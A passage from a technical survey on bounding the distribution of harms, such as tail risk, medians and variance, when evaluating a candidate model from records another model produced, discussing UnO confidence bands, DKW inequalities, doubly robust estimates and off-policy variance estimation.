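max over r of [F_β(r) − F_π(r)] ≤ share worse off ≤ 1 − max over r of [F_π(r) − F_β(r)]

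In the example, two people have a harm of at most 20 under β but only one does under π, so at least one person must be worse off under π, with a harm that rises above 20. One person has a harm below 10 under π and nobody does under β, so at least one person must be better off under π. The share of people who are worse off is therefore between one fifth and four fifths, and in the first table it is four fifths.

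Fan and Park also bound the variance of the effects. The variance is smallest when everyone keeps their rank and largest when the ranks reverse, so here it lies between 31 and 735. Because the lower bound is above zero, we can conclude from the two lists alone that the change does not affect everyone equally.

The difference between two medians is not necessarily the effect on a typical person, though people often read it that way. *Estimating Treatment Effects in Panel Data Without Parallel Trends* (2026) notes that differences between quantiles do not determine the distribution of individual effects without strong assumptions, such as rank invariance (everyone keeps their rank). Fan and Park show that rank invariance is not enough by itself, because the differences must also increase from the lowest quantile to the highest. If the five people had kept their ranks, the changes would have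 been −10, +5, −4, −9 and −9. The median change would have been −9, but the medians of the two lists differ by −4.

More data reduces only the sampling error in the bounds. Ruiz and Madrid Padilla (2022), in *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment*, calculated that an experiment with two equal arms needs 5,902 people to estimate both bounds to within 0.05 at 90% confidence. They also divided about nine million records from advertising experiments into 20 equal groups by predicted effect. In the group with the highest predictions, the share of users who would visit the advertiser's site only if assigned to see its ads was between 5.42% and 36.62%. Sampling error accounts for little of that range because the group had about 450,000 records.

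Recorded features can narrow the bounds. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derives the tightest possible bounds for yes-or-no outcomes. Let p_β(x) and p_π(x) be the probabilities of harm for people with features x. The share of people who would be harmed under π but not under β satisfies

E[max(p_π(X) − p_β(X), 0)] ≤ share newly harmed ≤ E[min(1 − p_β(X), p_π(X))]

If half of all people are harmed under each model and nothing else is known, the share newly harmed by the switch to π could be anything from 0 to 50%. Knowing a feature that divides people into groups can narrow this range. For example, if the switch lowers the probability of harm from 0.9 to 0.1 in one half of the population and raises it from 0.1 to 0.9 in the other, the share newly harmed is between 40% and 50%. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) extends such bounds to separate harm that a change causes directly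 from harm that it causes through an intermediate step.

The upper bound also means that the share of people newly harmed can never exceed the total share harmed under π. If a VaR limit ensures that at most 5% of people have a harm above τ, the switch can push at most 5% of people over that threshold, whatever the pairing. This guarantee is useful for rare, severe harms but weak for common ones. Kallus's general formula gives another guarantee for models that always make the same prediction for the same features. Only people whose prediction changes can be affected, so if two such models disagree about 3% of people, at most 3% can be worse off. This assumes, as Theia does, that the consequence depends on the prediction and not on which model made it.

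### The worst-affected people

CVaR can also describe the effects themselves, as the average change among the worst-affected fraction α. In *Treatment Effect Risk*, Kallus gives an example in which outcomes under both options are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the means are equal, the two distributions are identical, and every limit of the form "no worse than β" is met exactly. But the average harm to the worst-affected 10% is 1.75√(2 − 2ρ), where ρ here is the correlation between a person's two outcomes. This harm is 0 when ρ = 1, about 2.5 when ρ = 0, and 3.5 when ρ = −1.

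Kallus proves that the average effect on the worst-affected fraction α of people is at least as bad as it appears when each person's effect is replaced by the average among people with the same features. Those averages can be estimated. He applied this to a large French experiment on job counseling, considering a switch from private to public counselors. The switch would raise the share of people back in work within six months by an estimated 1.22 percentage points (90% confidence interval −0.35 to 2.8). Yet he found, at 90% confidence, that a group defined by recorded features, about 56% of participants, would do worse on average. Some people in that group may still be unharmed. If the average effect is positive, fewer than half of all participants can be harmed individually, because the outcome is yes-or-no.

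The method is better at proving harm than at ruling it out, because averaging over people with the same features hides some of the harm. Kallus's proofs show that errors in the estimated averages can hide more. When Kallus used only four features, the analysis detected no significant risk. A safety guarantee needs an upper bound on harm, which can be very loose. For the worst-affected 10%, the true harm can exceed the feature-based figure by up to five times the average standard deviation of effects among people with the same features.

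### Differences between people and luck

Even under a single model, one distribution of outcomes can describe very different situations. Suppose that half of all outcomes are a harm of 0 and half are a harm of 20. Perhaps everyone faces even odds each time, or perhaps half of the people always have 0 and the other half always have 20. The variance is 100 and CVaR at 5% is 20 in both cases. The law of total variance separates them:

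Var(R) = E[Var(R | person)] + Var(E[R | person])

The first term measures luck within one person's outcomes, and the second measures the spread between different people's expected harms. All of the variance is luck when everyone faces even odds, and all of it is between people when the victims are fixed. The distinction matters most when decisions repeat. After 100 independent decisions, people who face even odds have total harms of around 1,000, with a standard deviation of 100. If the victims are fixed, half of the people have a total of 0 and half have 2,000.

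The two terms cannot be separated with only one record per person. Norbury and Seymour (2018), in *Response heterogeneity*, describe the same problem in medicine, where researchers label patients as "responders" to a drug although their symptoms might have improved without it. Identifying real differences in response requires a trial in which each participant receives both the drug and the placebo more than once. Such trials are rare because they are long and expensive, and sometimes unethical. They also depend on each treatment wearing off before the next begins. A platform that makes daily predictions about the same users could collect repeated records more easily than a bank that grants someone one mortgage.

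Features again give a partial answer, in the form of a lower bound on the variance between people. If x replaces "person" in the formula, the second term becomes the variance between the averages of people with different features, which cannot exceed the variance between people. The same reasoning gives a lower bound on the variance of individual effects. If some feature sets person 5 apart from the other four, the average effects in the two groups are −50 and +5.75, and the variance between the groups is about 497, close to the full variance of 523.

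Luck can also give people worse outcomes under a new option that doesn't change their chances. In an example from *What's the Harm?*, everyone has a 50% chance of a good outcome under both the old option and the new one, and the two outcomes are independent. A quarter of people would therefore have a good outcome under the old option and a bad one under the new. When outcomes depend heavily on luck, the change in a person's expected harm measures injury better than the share of people whose outcomes would be worse.

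### Limits for separate groups

A limit on a group's mean comes closer to a promise about effects, because the change in that mean is the average effect on the group's members. If persons 1 to 4 form a group, their mean harm rises from 25 to 30.75, and π fails a limit for this group that it passed for the whole population.

Group limits are still needed when tail measures are used. Suppose a new model keeps harm at 80 for 5% of people, raises it from 0 to 30 for another 10%, and lowers it from 10 to 6 for the remaining 85%. The mean falls from 12.5 to 12.1, the median falls from 10 to 6, and CVaR at 5% stays at 80. Only the variance rises. A limit on the mean harm of the 10% would catch the problem, but only if someone had defined that group.

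Each additional group makes it harder for a model to pass. With 20 equal groups instead of one population, each group's margin of error is about 4.5 times as wide. When any group has too little data, the method returns no model, which Weber and colleagues regard as a safeguard against favoring well-represented groups. But one small group can then block a model that would help everyone, including that group. A limit on the CVaR of feature-based average effects would cover every group that the features can define and that makes up at least a fraction α of the population, so the groups would not need to be listed. This limit would need a bound that stays valid when the estimated effects are too optimistic.

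### When τ is the behavior model's own level

Setting the limit τ at "no worse than β" requires β's true level, which nobody knows exactly. Weber and colleagues estimate it from the records, but Theia's test treats τ as a known constant. The guarantee then compares π with an estimate that may be too high. This problem does not arise when τ is a target fixed in advance, such as a legal maximum.

The error can be large. Suppose a company estimates τ from one batch of records and tests π on a second batch of the same size, with equally variable values. If π's true mean is barely above β's, the difference between the two averages has twice the variance that the test allows for, so a nominal failure probability of 10% becomes about 18%.

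Weber and colleagues compute τ from the whole dataset, including the test records, so the errors in the two averages are correlated. Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024), in *Δ-OPE*, write out the variance of the difference between two estimated means:

Var(difference) = Var(π's estimate) + Var(β's estimate) − 2 Cov(π's estimate, β's estimate)

Treating τ as a constant makes the test too strict if the covariance is large enough that the difference varies less than π's estimate alone, and too lenient if the covariance is small or negative. In the earlier importance-weight example, if the repercussion after each prediction does not vary, the weighted outcomes ρR are 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 and 3 × 1 = 3, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The differences ρR − R are −2.5 and 2, with a standard deviation of 1.8, so a margin that ignores the error in τ would be one-ninth as wide as it should be. This candidate is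 far enough ahead of β to pass even with the correct margin, but a closer one might pass by luck.

For means, the fix is to average (ρ − 1)R over the held-out records. The expected value of this average is the mean under π minus the mean under β, so one upper bound on that difference covers both errors at the full δ. In simulations of recommendation systems, Jeunen and Ustimenko found that estimating the difference directly detected real differences more often than checking whether two separate confidence intervals overlapped. A candidate identical to β has ρ = 1 in every record, so its estimated difference is zero. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) also measures a new policy directly against the old one, for sequences of decisions. The method can improve on the old policy where its model of the world is accurate and fall back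 on the old policy elsewhere.

This subtraction does not work for the median, variance and CVaR, because they are not averages of one value per record. Instead, the user can compute an upper bound U on π's level and a lower bound L on β's level, each of which fails with probability at most δ/2, and accept π only if U ≤ L. Both bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, even if they use the same records. When they both hold and U ≤ L, π's level is at most β's level. The method of Chandak and colleagues can supply such bounds for all of these measures at once, from one confidence band for each model.

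The joint bound is hard to satisfy because the two margins add up. Even a copy of β would usually fail, since U is normally above β's true level and L below it. A user who can tolerate a small deterioration ε can accept π when U ≤ L + ε. The promise is then that π's level is at most ε above β's.

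## Bounding the whole outcome distribution with another model's data

To test a limit on the variance, median or CVaR, a training method needs an upper bound on that quantity under the candidate model π, computed from records that the behavior model β produced. The universal off-policy estimator (UnO) of Chandak and colleagues estimates the candidate's entire CDF, puts a confidence band around it, and uses the band to bound any feature of the distribution. UnO requires largely the same data conditions as Theia, including overlap and known probabilities under β.

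### Weighting the indicator instead of the outcome

Theia multiplies each repercussion R by its importance weight ρ. The products have the same mean as the candidate's outcomes but a different distribution. In the earlier example, β predicts "will engage" with probability 0.8 and the candidate does so with probability 0.4. Suppose the repercussion is always 5 after that prediction and 1 after the other. Under the candidate, 40% of outcomes are 5 and 60% are 1. But the weighted outcomes in β's records are 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 in 80% of cases and 3 × 1 = 3 in 20%.

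| | Outcomes under π | Weighted outcomes ρR |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Variance | 3.84 | 0.04 |
| Median | 1 | 2.5 |
| CVaR at 5% | 5 | 3 |

Multiplying R by the weight ρ changes the size of each outcome, when the weight should change how often the outcome counts. This makes no difference to the mean, because each outcome contributes its frequency times its size. But it does change the variance, median and conditional value at risk, and here it would make the candidate's outcomes look far less variable, and the worst of them far milder, than they are.

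UnO multiplies ρ by an indicator instead. The indicator 1{R ≤ v} is 1 when the repercussion is at most v and 0 otherwise, so its mean is the probability that R ≤ v. For a person with features x, the weighted indicator has the mean

Σ β(x,ŷ) × [π(x,ŷ) / β(x,ŷ)] × Pr(R ≤ v | x,ŷ) = Σ π(x,ŷ) × Pr(R ≤ v | x,ŷ)

where the sums run over the possible predictions ŷ. The β terms cancel as they did for the mean, and averaging over people gives the candidate's CDF at v. In the example, only the "will not" records have R ≤ 1, so the weighted share at v = 1 is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, which is correct.

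With n records, the estimate is

F̂(v) = (1/n) Σ ρᵢ 1{Rᵢ ≤ v}

Chandak and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average at every v, and that its largest error over all v goes to zero as the amount of data grows. They developed it for sequences of decisions, where ρ is the product of one ratio per decision and the variance of ρ can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence.

### An example with five records

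Suppose harm runs from 0 to 100 and there are five records. Each record raises the estimated CDF by ρ/5 at its own harm value.

| Harm R | Weight ρ | Step ρ/5 | F̂(R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 30 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 80 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

The estimated median under the candidate is 5, the smallest harm at which F̂ reaches 0.5, although the middle record has a harm of 10. The estimated mean is 28.2, the sum of each harm multiplied by its step. This equals the average of ρR that Theia would compute.

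The last entry is 1.1, which is impossible for a probability. This can happen because the weights average 1 in the long run, but in a small sample their average can be higher or lower. If the steps added up to only 0.8, F̂ would never reach the 90% level, and UnO would take the largest recorded outcome as the 90% quantile.

One remedy is to cap F̂ at 1. Another is to divide by the sum of the weights, here 5.5, instead of by n. The steps then add up to 1, and the estimate usually varies less between samples, but it is no longer right on average. With a single record, the weight cancels out, and the result estimates β's distribution rather than the candidate's.

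### A confidence band around the estimate

For unweighted data there is a classical solution, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality of 1956, for which Pascal Massart found the best constant in 1990. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true CDF lies within

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the observed one at every v simultaneously. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin for a single v, so covering the entire curve costs nothing extra. With 10,000 records and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.0136.

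The DKW inequality applies to a curve that rises by 1/n at each record and ends at 1. The steps in UnO's curve vary in height and may not sum to 1, and the largest possible step height may be unknown. DKW also requires every record to come from the same distribution, but a company may have collected its records under several successive models.

Chandak and colleagues therefore build the band from separate intervals. At any fixed value κ, the random variable ρ1{R ≤ κ} has mean F(κ), so any valid confidence interval for a mean gives an interval for F(κ). They choose a few values of κ, called key points, and allow the interval at the i-th key point to fail with probability δᵢ. The chance that at least one interval fails is at most the sum of the δᵢ, so they keep that sum at or below δ.

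A CDF never decreases, so a lower bound at a key point κ also holds everywhere to the right of κ, and an upper bound at κ also holds everywhere to the left. UnO uses this to bound the CDF between key points. Since a CDF's values are probabilities, UnO can clip the band to lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose the key points are harms of 10 and 50, each with a failure probability of 0.025, and the intervals are 0.5 to 0.7 at 10 and 0.8 to 1.05 at 50. Clipping gives this band:

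| Harm v | Lower curve | Upper curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to just below 10 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Between 10 and 50 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50 to just below 100 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |

More key points leave smaller gaps, but each then gets a smaller share of δ and a wider interval. In their experiments, Chandak and colleagues used about ln n key points, which is nine for 10,000 records. They used 5% of the data to search for the positions and the division of δ that would minimize the band's area, and computed the band from the other 95%. The band is valid as long as the choice of key points does not depend on the records used to compute the intervals, though a poor choice makes it wide. A user who cares about only one quantity can choose key points that tighten its bound, for example by placing most of them among the severe harms when the limit is on CVaR.

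### The worst distribution inside the band

To find an upper bound on a quantity ψ, UnO looks for the CDF inside the band that makes ψ as large as possible:

U = sup of ψ(F) over every CDF F inside the band

Of all the curves in the band, the lower one gives the highest mean, quantiles and CVaR, because it puts as much probability as possible on high harms. In the example, the lower curve describes a population with 50% of people at 10, 30% at 50 and 20% at 100. The upper bounds are therefore 40 for the mean, 10 for the median and 100 for the CVaR at 5%. The CVaR bound is useless here because the data cannot rule out that a fifth of people suffer the maximum harm.

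Variance is largest when outcomes are concentrated at both extremes. The CDF with the largest variance follows the upper curve at low harms, then stays flat until it joins the lower curve. In the example, it puts 70% of people at 0, 10% at 50 and 20% at 100, which gives a variance of 1,625.

All of these bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Whenever the true CDF is inside the band, the bounds on its mean, variance, median and CVaR all hold, because each is the maximum over a set that includes the true CDF. A user can therefore bound ten quantities without dividing δ by ten, and can choose which ones after seeing the band.

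Someone who needs upper bounds only on the mean, quantiles and CVaR can use all of δ for the lower curve. An upper bound on variance requires both curves.

### Why the worst possible value has to be known

The last step of the lower curve, from 0.8 to 1, is at 100 only because harm cannot exceed 100. This maximum affects the band even when every record is far below it. If 10,000 unweighted records all have a harm of 10, the two-sided DKW margin at δ = 0.05 is 0.0136, so the band still allows up to 1.36% of people to have a harm of 100.

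| Upper bound on | If harm is between 0 and 100 | If harm is between 0 and 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 11.2 | 23.4 |
| Median | 10 | 10 |
| Variance | 110 | 13,100 |
| CVaR at 5% | 34 | 279 |

For CVaR, the unseen 1.36% makes up 27% of the worst 5% of outcomes, so the bound for the first range is 0.27 × 100 + 0.73 × 10, or about 34. If the range is ten times as wide, the same records give a bound eight times as high. With no known maximum, the upper bounds on the mean, variance and CVaR are infinite, leaving only the median with a finite one.

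Part of the looseness comes from DKW, whose margin is equally wide everywhere. If the user had chosen a harm of 10 in advance as the only key point, an exact binomial bound would show with 95% confidence that at most 0.03% of people suffer a greater harm. The bound on CVaR would then be about 10.5 if the maximum harm is 100, but this calculation still needs that maximum.

No method can do without it. Imagine a population that is identical except that one person in a million suffers a harm of M. A sample of 10,000 contains no such person 99% of the time, and then looks the same as the sample of tens. If a method gives any finite upper bound on the mean for that sample, a large enough M puts the true mean above the bound, and for that population the bound fails 99% of the time. Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved the general result in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric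 problems*. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, sets out its conditions: every distribution under consideration has a finite mean, every number is the mean of one of them, and any mixture of two of them is also allowed. Chen applies the argument to outcomes that cannot be negative, and concludes that no useful upper bound on their mean exists without a further restriction.

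CVaR has the same problem, because it is never below the mean, so a finite bound on it would also bound the mean. The variance is even more sensitive to the rare harm, which enters it squared. The median doesn't have this problem, because moving one person in a million cannot shift it beyond the values the band already allows.

A financial loss or a medical bill may have no obvious worst value, unlike a rating or a count of days in a month. Whoever sets the limit then has to supply a maximum from outside the data or count every harm above some cap as equal to the cap.

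### UnO's experiments

Chandak and colleagues tested UnO in three simulated settings: an open-source version of an FDA-approved type 1 diabetes simulator, a recommender system, and a gridworld in which an agent navigates with only partial information about its position. In the diabetes setting, a policy chooses two parameters of the formula for insulin doses before meals, and each record covers one day. The old policy was an equal mixture of the new policy and random choice. The gridworld experiments also used a second old policy that was closer to the new one. The outcomes were returns, for which higher is better, so CVaR measured the lowest returns. Each experiment had 30 trials with δ = 0.05.

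UnO's estimates approached the true CDF, mean, variance, quantiles and CVaR in all three settings. The bounds on the median tightened fastest, while those on the variance and CVaR needed more data because they depend heavily on the tails. The upper and lower bounds on the same quantity also tightened at different rates. The upper bound on the variance, which is the one required for a variance limit, depends on the two parts of the band that clipping helps least, and these parts were the slowest to tighten.

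The team also compared UnO with bounds designed for a single quantity. For the mean, UnO was competitive with a specialized bound from 2015. For the variance, it often needed only a tenth as much data as a specialized bound that Chandak and two others had published earlier in 2021. They attribute this to the specialized bound squaring a weighted average, which magnifies the effect of large weights, while UnO uses each weight only once. The weights in these experiments multiply over many decisions, so the advantage may be smaller for a classifier that makes one prediction per person.

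A second version of UnO uses the bootstrap. It draws many new datasets from the records with replacement, computes the quantity in each, and takes limits from the spread of the results, with a correction for bias and skew. These intervals were much narrower than the guaranteed ones, even though each was held to a failure rate of δ/4 to make the comparison of four quantities fair. But their coverage is only approximate, and for a limit on rare harms, a guarantee matters most when the records contain none of those harms. If all 10,000 records equal 10, for example, every resample also consists entirely of tens, so the bootstrap's upper bound on CVaR is exactly 10, however large the worst possible harm is.

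A bound that fails 5% of the time would fail once or twice in 30 trials, so the experiments are too small to confirm the failure rate, and the evidence for it comes from the proof. Chandak and colleagues also left policy improvement to future work, so the experiments do not show how often a training method that relies on these bounds would find an acceptable model.

### Changes between data collection and deployment

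Every bound so far describes the candidate's outcomes in the population that produced the records. UnO has one extension for abrupt changes in that population, such as when a medical treatment is given to a new demographic group, and another for gradual changes.

For an abrupt change, the user must state a number η such that the candidate's CDF in the new population differs from its CDF in the old one by at most η at every v. UnO then lowers the lower curve by η and raises the upper curve by η, and a one-line proof shows that the wider bounds hold in the new population. The user has to choose η from outside knowledge, since the difference between the populations can't be estimated from old records.

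Even a small η can greatly loosen the bounds on tail measures. With the 10,000 records that each show a harm of 10, and harms between 0 and 100, an η of 0.01 raises the bound on CVaR at 5% from 34 to 52. With unlimited records, the bound would still be 28. If η is 0.05 or more, the bound is 100 regardless of the data, because the entire worst 5% could consist of people whom the change has harmed. The bound on the median stays at 10 in all of these cases.

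UnO handles gradual change by forecasting the CDF. It assumes the CDF at each v follows a smooth curve over time, built from known functions such as waves of different lengths. Each record gives one noisy value, ρ1{R ≤ κ}, at each key point κ, and a regression on these values extends the trend to the next period. The intervals are approximate because they come from the wild bootstrap, which randomly perturbs the regression's errors.

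Chandak and colleagues tested this on a recommender system in which users' interest in five items changed over 1,000 episodes. With no drift, the ordinary band was narrower than the forecasting band and contained the true future CDF at approximately the right rate. With drift, the ordinary band missed the future CDF, badly when the drift was fast. The forecasting band was more accurate but wider. This is encouraging for recurring patterns like seasonal demand, but a sudden change unlike anything in the records would violate the assumption of a smooth trend.

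The old and new models may also use different features. For example, a bank's old model may have used race or gender, which the law now bars the new model from using. UnO remains valid as long as each record includes the probability that the old model gave to its own prediction. The new model doesn't need the features behind that probability. If staff made the old decisions, nobody recorded these probabilities. The user can estimate them, but the bounds are then no longer guaranteed to hold.

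### Error bounds from a single number

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, developed a similar method independently, for one decision per person. Their algorithm, OPRA, also estimates the CDF with weighted indicators, but it converts the error in the CDF into an error in each quantity with a single multiplication. This works for quantities that the paper calls Lipschitz risk functionals, meaning that some constant L satisfies

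|ψ(F) − ψ(F′)| ≤ L × (largest gap between F and F′)

for any two CDFs. If the CDF estimate is within ε of the truth everywhere, the estimate of ψ is within Lε. For outcomes between 0 and D, L is D for the mean, D/α for CVaR and 3D² for the variance. VaR has no such constant, because a tiny change in the CDF can make it jump, as model B showed. A band still gives a valid bound on VaR, but Huang and colleagues leave open how quickly it shrinks with more data.

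CVaR needs so much data because of the constants. At α = 0.05, an error in the CDF can cause 20 times as much error in CVaR as in the mean. Since the error in the CDF shrinks as 1/√n, estimating CVaR as precisely as the mean takes about 400 times as many records.

Multiplying by L is simpler than searching the band but gives looser bounds. For the 10,000 records of 10, it gives upper bounds of 11.4 for the mean, 37 for CVaR and 407 for the variance, while the worst CDF in the band gives 11.2, 34 and 110.

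Huang and colleagues also proved the first inequality of the DKW type for weighted data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the clipped estimate is within

4ρ_max ln(4/δ) / n + 2√(2E[ρ²] ln(4/δ) / n)

of the candidate's CDF at every v, where ρ_max is the largest possible weight and E[ρ²] is the average squared weight. With the weights of 0.5 and 3 from the earlier example, E[ρ²] is 2. For 10,000 records and δ = 0.05 the margin is then 0.089, over six times the DKW margin for unweighted data. On a harm scale from 0 to 100, this means an error of up to 8.9 in the mean. For CVaR at 5% the permitted error is 178, more than the whole scale. To bring it down to 10 would take about 2.8 million records, compared with about 8,000 for the mean.

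A better proof could improve the constants but not remove the dependence on the weights. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) showed that, given enough data, every method's worst-case error is at least a constant times √(E[ρ²]/n).

### Doubly robust estimates

Information from outside the weighted records can still help in favorable cases. Suppose the user has a model Ḡ(v; x, ŷ) that predicts the probability of R ≤ v from a person's features and the prediction. The doubly robust estimate of Huang and colleagues is the average over the records of

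Ḡ(v; x, π) + ρ × (1{R ≤ v} − Ḡ(v; x, Ŷ))

The first term averages the outcome model's forecast over the candidate's possible predictions. The second term uses the records to correct the forecast's errors. If β's probabilities are known, the estimate is right on average even when the outcome model is inaccurate. Large weights distort the estimate less when the outcome model is good, because they multiply only small differences.

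In the 2021 experiments, Huang and colleagues turned two public classification datasets into decision problems and ran each 500 times. On PageBlocks, where the outcome model was fairly accurate, the doubly robust estimate needed about a tenth as much data as plain weighting for the same error. On OptDigits, where the outcome model was poor at first, the doubly robust estimate did worse than plain weighting with small samples but better beyond roughly 1,000 records.

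These gains do not carry over to the proven bound, which does not depend on how accurate the outcome model is. For the 10,000 records with weights of 0.5 and 3, the bound allows an error of 0.79 in a probability, so it guarantees almost nothing. Huang and colleagues identify finding a tighter bound as an open problem. *Doubly-Robust Estimation of Counterfactual Policy Mean Embeddings* (Zenati, Bozkurt and Gretton, 2025) presents a different doubly robust method, which represents the whole outcome distribution with kernel functions and can test whether distributions differ. The test relies on a normal approximation for large samples, so it does not provide a finite-sample guarantee.

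### Rare harms, missing overlap and repeated checks

When bounding rare harms, a poor choice of calculation can waste data. In the five-record example, the share of people with a harm above 30 can be estimated as the weighted share above 30, which is 0.2 from the single record at 80, or as one minus the weighted share at or below 30, which is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Both calculations are right on average, but their precision can differ greatly. If no one's harm ever exceeds v, the first gives exactly 0 in every sample. The second gives one minus the average weight, so if the weights happen to average 0.97, it gives an estimate of 3%. For this reason, the 2022 paper by Huang and colleagues proposed directly weighting the harms that exceed v.

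Bourigault and Bourigault (2026), in *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification*, measured the difference on RouterBench, a dataset of 36,481 prompts with the answers and costs of five language models. A router decides which model answers each prompt. The task was to choose one of 32 routers and certify that it would keep at least 95% of requests within a cost limit. When the old router had picked models uniformly at random, weighting the requests over the limit required about 1,900 records for a 90% chance of certifying a router, while weighting the requests within the limit required 26,700. At the 99% level, the figures were 8,600 and more than 300,000.

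With 3,640 records, certification based on exceedances allowed routers with an average quality of 0.607, while the other approach almost always fell back on a reference router with a quality of about 0.305. Bourigault and Bourigault also prove that, in a family of simple problems, any method that keeps only the weighted within-limit indicators needs more data by a factor on the order of p/(1 − p), which is 19 at the 95% level and 99 at the 99% level. A company can avoid this by storing two more numbers, the sum of the weights and the sum of their squares, and recovering the exceedance bound by subtraction. Methods that correct for the average weight also avoid the problem.

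In UnO's original sign convention, high returns are good, so the bad outcomes are at the low end and the indicator "at most v" counts them directly. A user who switches to a measure of harm should also switch the indicator and weight the cases above v.

Wan, Li and Wu (2026), in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, handle missing overlap by assuming the worst about the people affected. For those people, the unknown probability of R ≤ v must still be between 0 and 1, so the bound stays finite. If 2% of people lack overlap, the lower curve drops by 0.02, and up to 40% of the worst 5% of outcomes may be at the maximum harm. The paper's bounds also hold for an entire class of models at once, so the same records can be used both to choose a model and to bound its outcomes. The paper describes general risk measures as no harder to optimize than the mean. Their error does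 fall at the same rate with more data, but for CVaR it still includes the factor of 1/α.

*PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (2025) introduces an algorithm that returns a range for one new person's outcome, adjusted to that person's features, instead of bounding the distribution for everyone. With a chosen confidence, the range has the required probability of containing the outcome.

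Ordinary bands are valid for one sample size, fixed in advance, so a platform cannot safely recompute its band every week and deploy the candidate as soon as the bound looks good. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) provides a band for the candidate's CDF that holds at all sample sizes simultaneously, so the platform can stop at any time. *Anytime Valid Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) extends this to data whose distribution changes over time or depends on earlier observations, and needs no upper limit on the weights. Its band covers the average of the distributions so far and can be very wide when the data follow a trend. It does not bound next month's distribution, so a platform that expects further change still needs an assumption like η or a smooth trend.

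## Limiting the variance

UnO's confidence band gives an upper bound on the variance as well as bounds on the other quantities. A training method that only needs to limit the variance can bound it directly, in fewer steps. But importance weights make it easy to get even a simple variance estimate wrong.

### Two different variances

The variance of outcomes, σ², measures how much the repercussion R differs between cases under the candidate model π. It is a fixed property of the model and the quantity that a variance limit restricts. The variance of an estimate measures how much a calculated average would change from one dataset to another, and it shrinks as the data grow. Theia's t-test uses the variance of the estimate, so it computes the spread of the weighted outcomes ρR, which does not indicate the size of σ².

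Suppose β makes each of two predictions with probability 1/2, and π makes the first with probability 0.9, so the weights are 1.8 and 0.2. One prediction always leads to a harm of 1 and the other to a harm of 0.

| | Harm of 1 follows the first prediction | Harm of 1 follows the second |
|---|---|---|
| Mean under π | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Variance under π | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Weighted outcomes in β's records | 1.8 or 0 | 0 or 0.2 |
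| Variance of the weighted outcomes | 0.81 | 0.01 |

The true variance is the same in both columns, since exchanging the 0s and 1s doesn't change how far apart the outcomes are. The variance of the weighted outcomes is nine times too large in one column and nine times too small in the other. The larger value, 0.81, is impossible for outcomes between 0 and 1, whose variance can't exceed 0.25. It is instead the value needed to find the standard error of the estimated mean. With 100 records, that mean has a variance of 0.81/100 and so a standard error of 0.09.

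### Estimating the variance from another model's records

Chandak, Shankar and Thomas (2021), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation*, took on the problem of estimating and bounding σ² from β's records, which they describe as previously open. They start with two natural estimators. One is the sample variance of ρR, which fails as above. The other weights each squared distance from the estimated mean:

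(1/(n − 1)) Σ ρᵢ (Rᵢ − μ̂)², where μ̂ = (1/n) Σ ρⱼRⱼ

This is more sensible, but it is still wrong on average. Their counterexample has two predictions, a and b, with outcomes 1 and 0. The candidate always predicts a, so its true variance is 0. The behavior model predicts each half of the time, so a has a weight of 2 and b a weight of 0. With two records there are four equally likely datasets:

| Recorded predictions | Sample variance of ρR | Weighted squared distances | Split-sample estimate |
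|---|---|---|---|
| a, a | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| a, b | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| b, a | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| b, b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 0 |

More data reduces the error in only one of the two estimates. In this example, the average of the weighted squared distances is 1/(n − 1), so with 101 records it is off by 0.01. The sample variance of ρR stays at 1 on average, however large the dataset.

Powers of the weights cause the problem. Multiplying by ρ converts an average under β into an average under π, but multiplying by ρ² leaves a factor of ρ inside the average under π. Both estimators contain such powers when expanded, because each record's weight appears in its own outcome and again in the estimated mean. Products of two different records' weights don't cause this problem, because the records are independent and each weight averages 1.

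Chandak and colleagues therefore start from another formula for the variance, the mean of the square minus the square of the mean:

σ² = E[ρR²] − E[ρR]²

The first term contains each weight once. For the second, they divide the records into two halves, estimate the mean in each half, and multiply the two estimates, so that no weight multiplies itself. The resulting variance estimate is correct on average for any number of records and approaches σ² as the data grow. In the first example, the two terms are 0.9 and 0.81, and their difference is 0.09, the correct variance.

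The last column of the table shows that the estimated variance can be negative, although a true variance cannot. If both records are a, the estimate is −2. Raising negative estimates to zero makes them look reasonable but brings back a bias, because the average in the table would then be 0.5 instead of 0. Larger samples can also give negative estimates. In the first example, with 100 records, roughly one estimate in eight would be below zero.

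### An upper bound from two averages

An upper limit on the variance is a number U that falls below σ² with probability at most δ. The same formula provides one, and the records don't need to be split. The variance is largest when E[ρR²] is as high and E[ρR]² is as low as the data allow. So the user computes an upper bound on E[ρR²] and an interval for E[ρR], then subtracts the smallest square of any number in the interval from the upper bound. Finding that smallest square is called interval propagation. If the interval runs from 0.2 to 0.5, the smallest square is 0.04. If it runs from −0.1 to 0.3, the smallest square is 0, because the interval includes 0.

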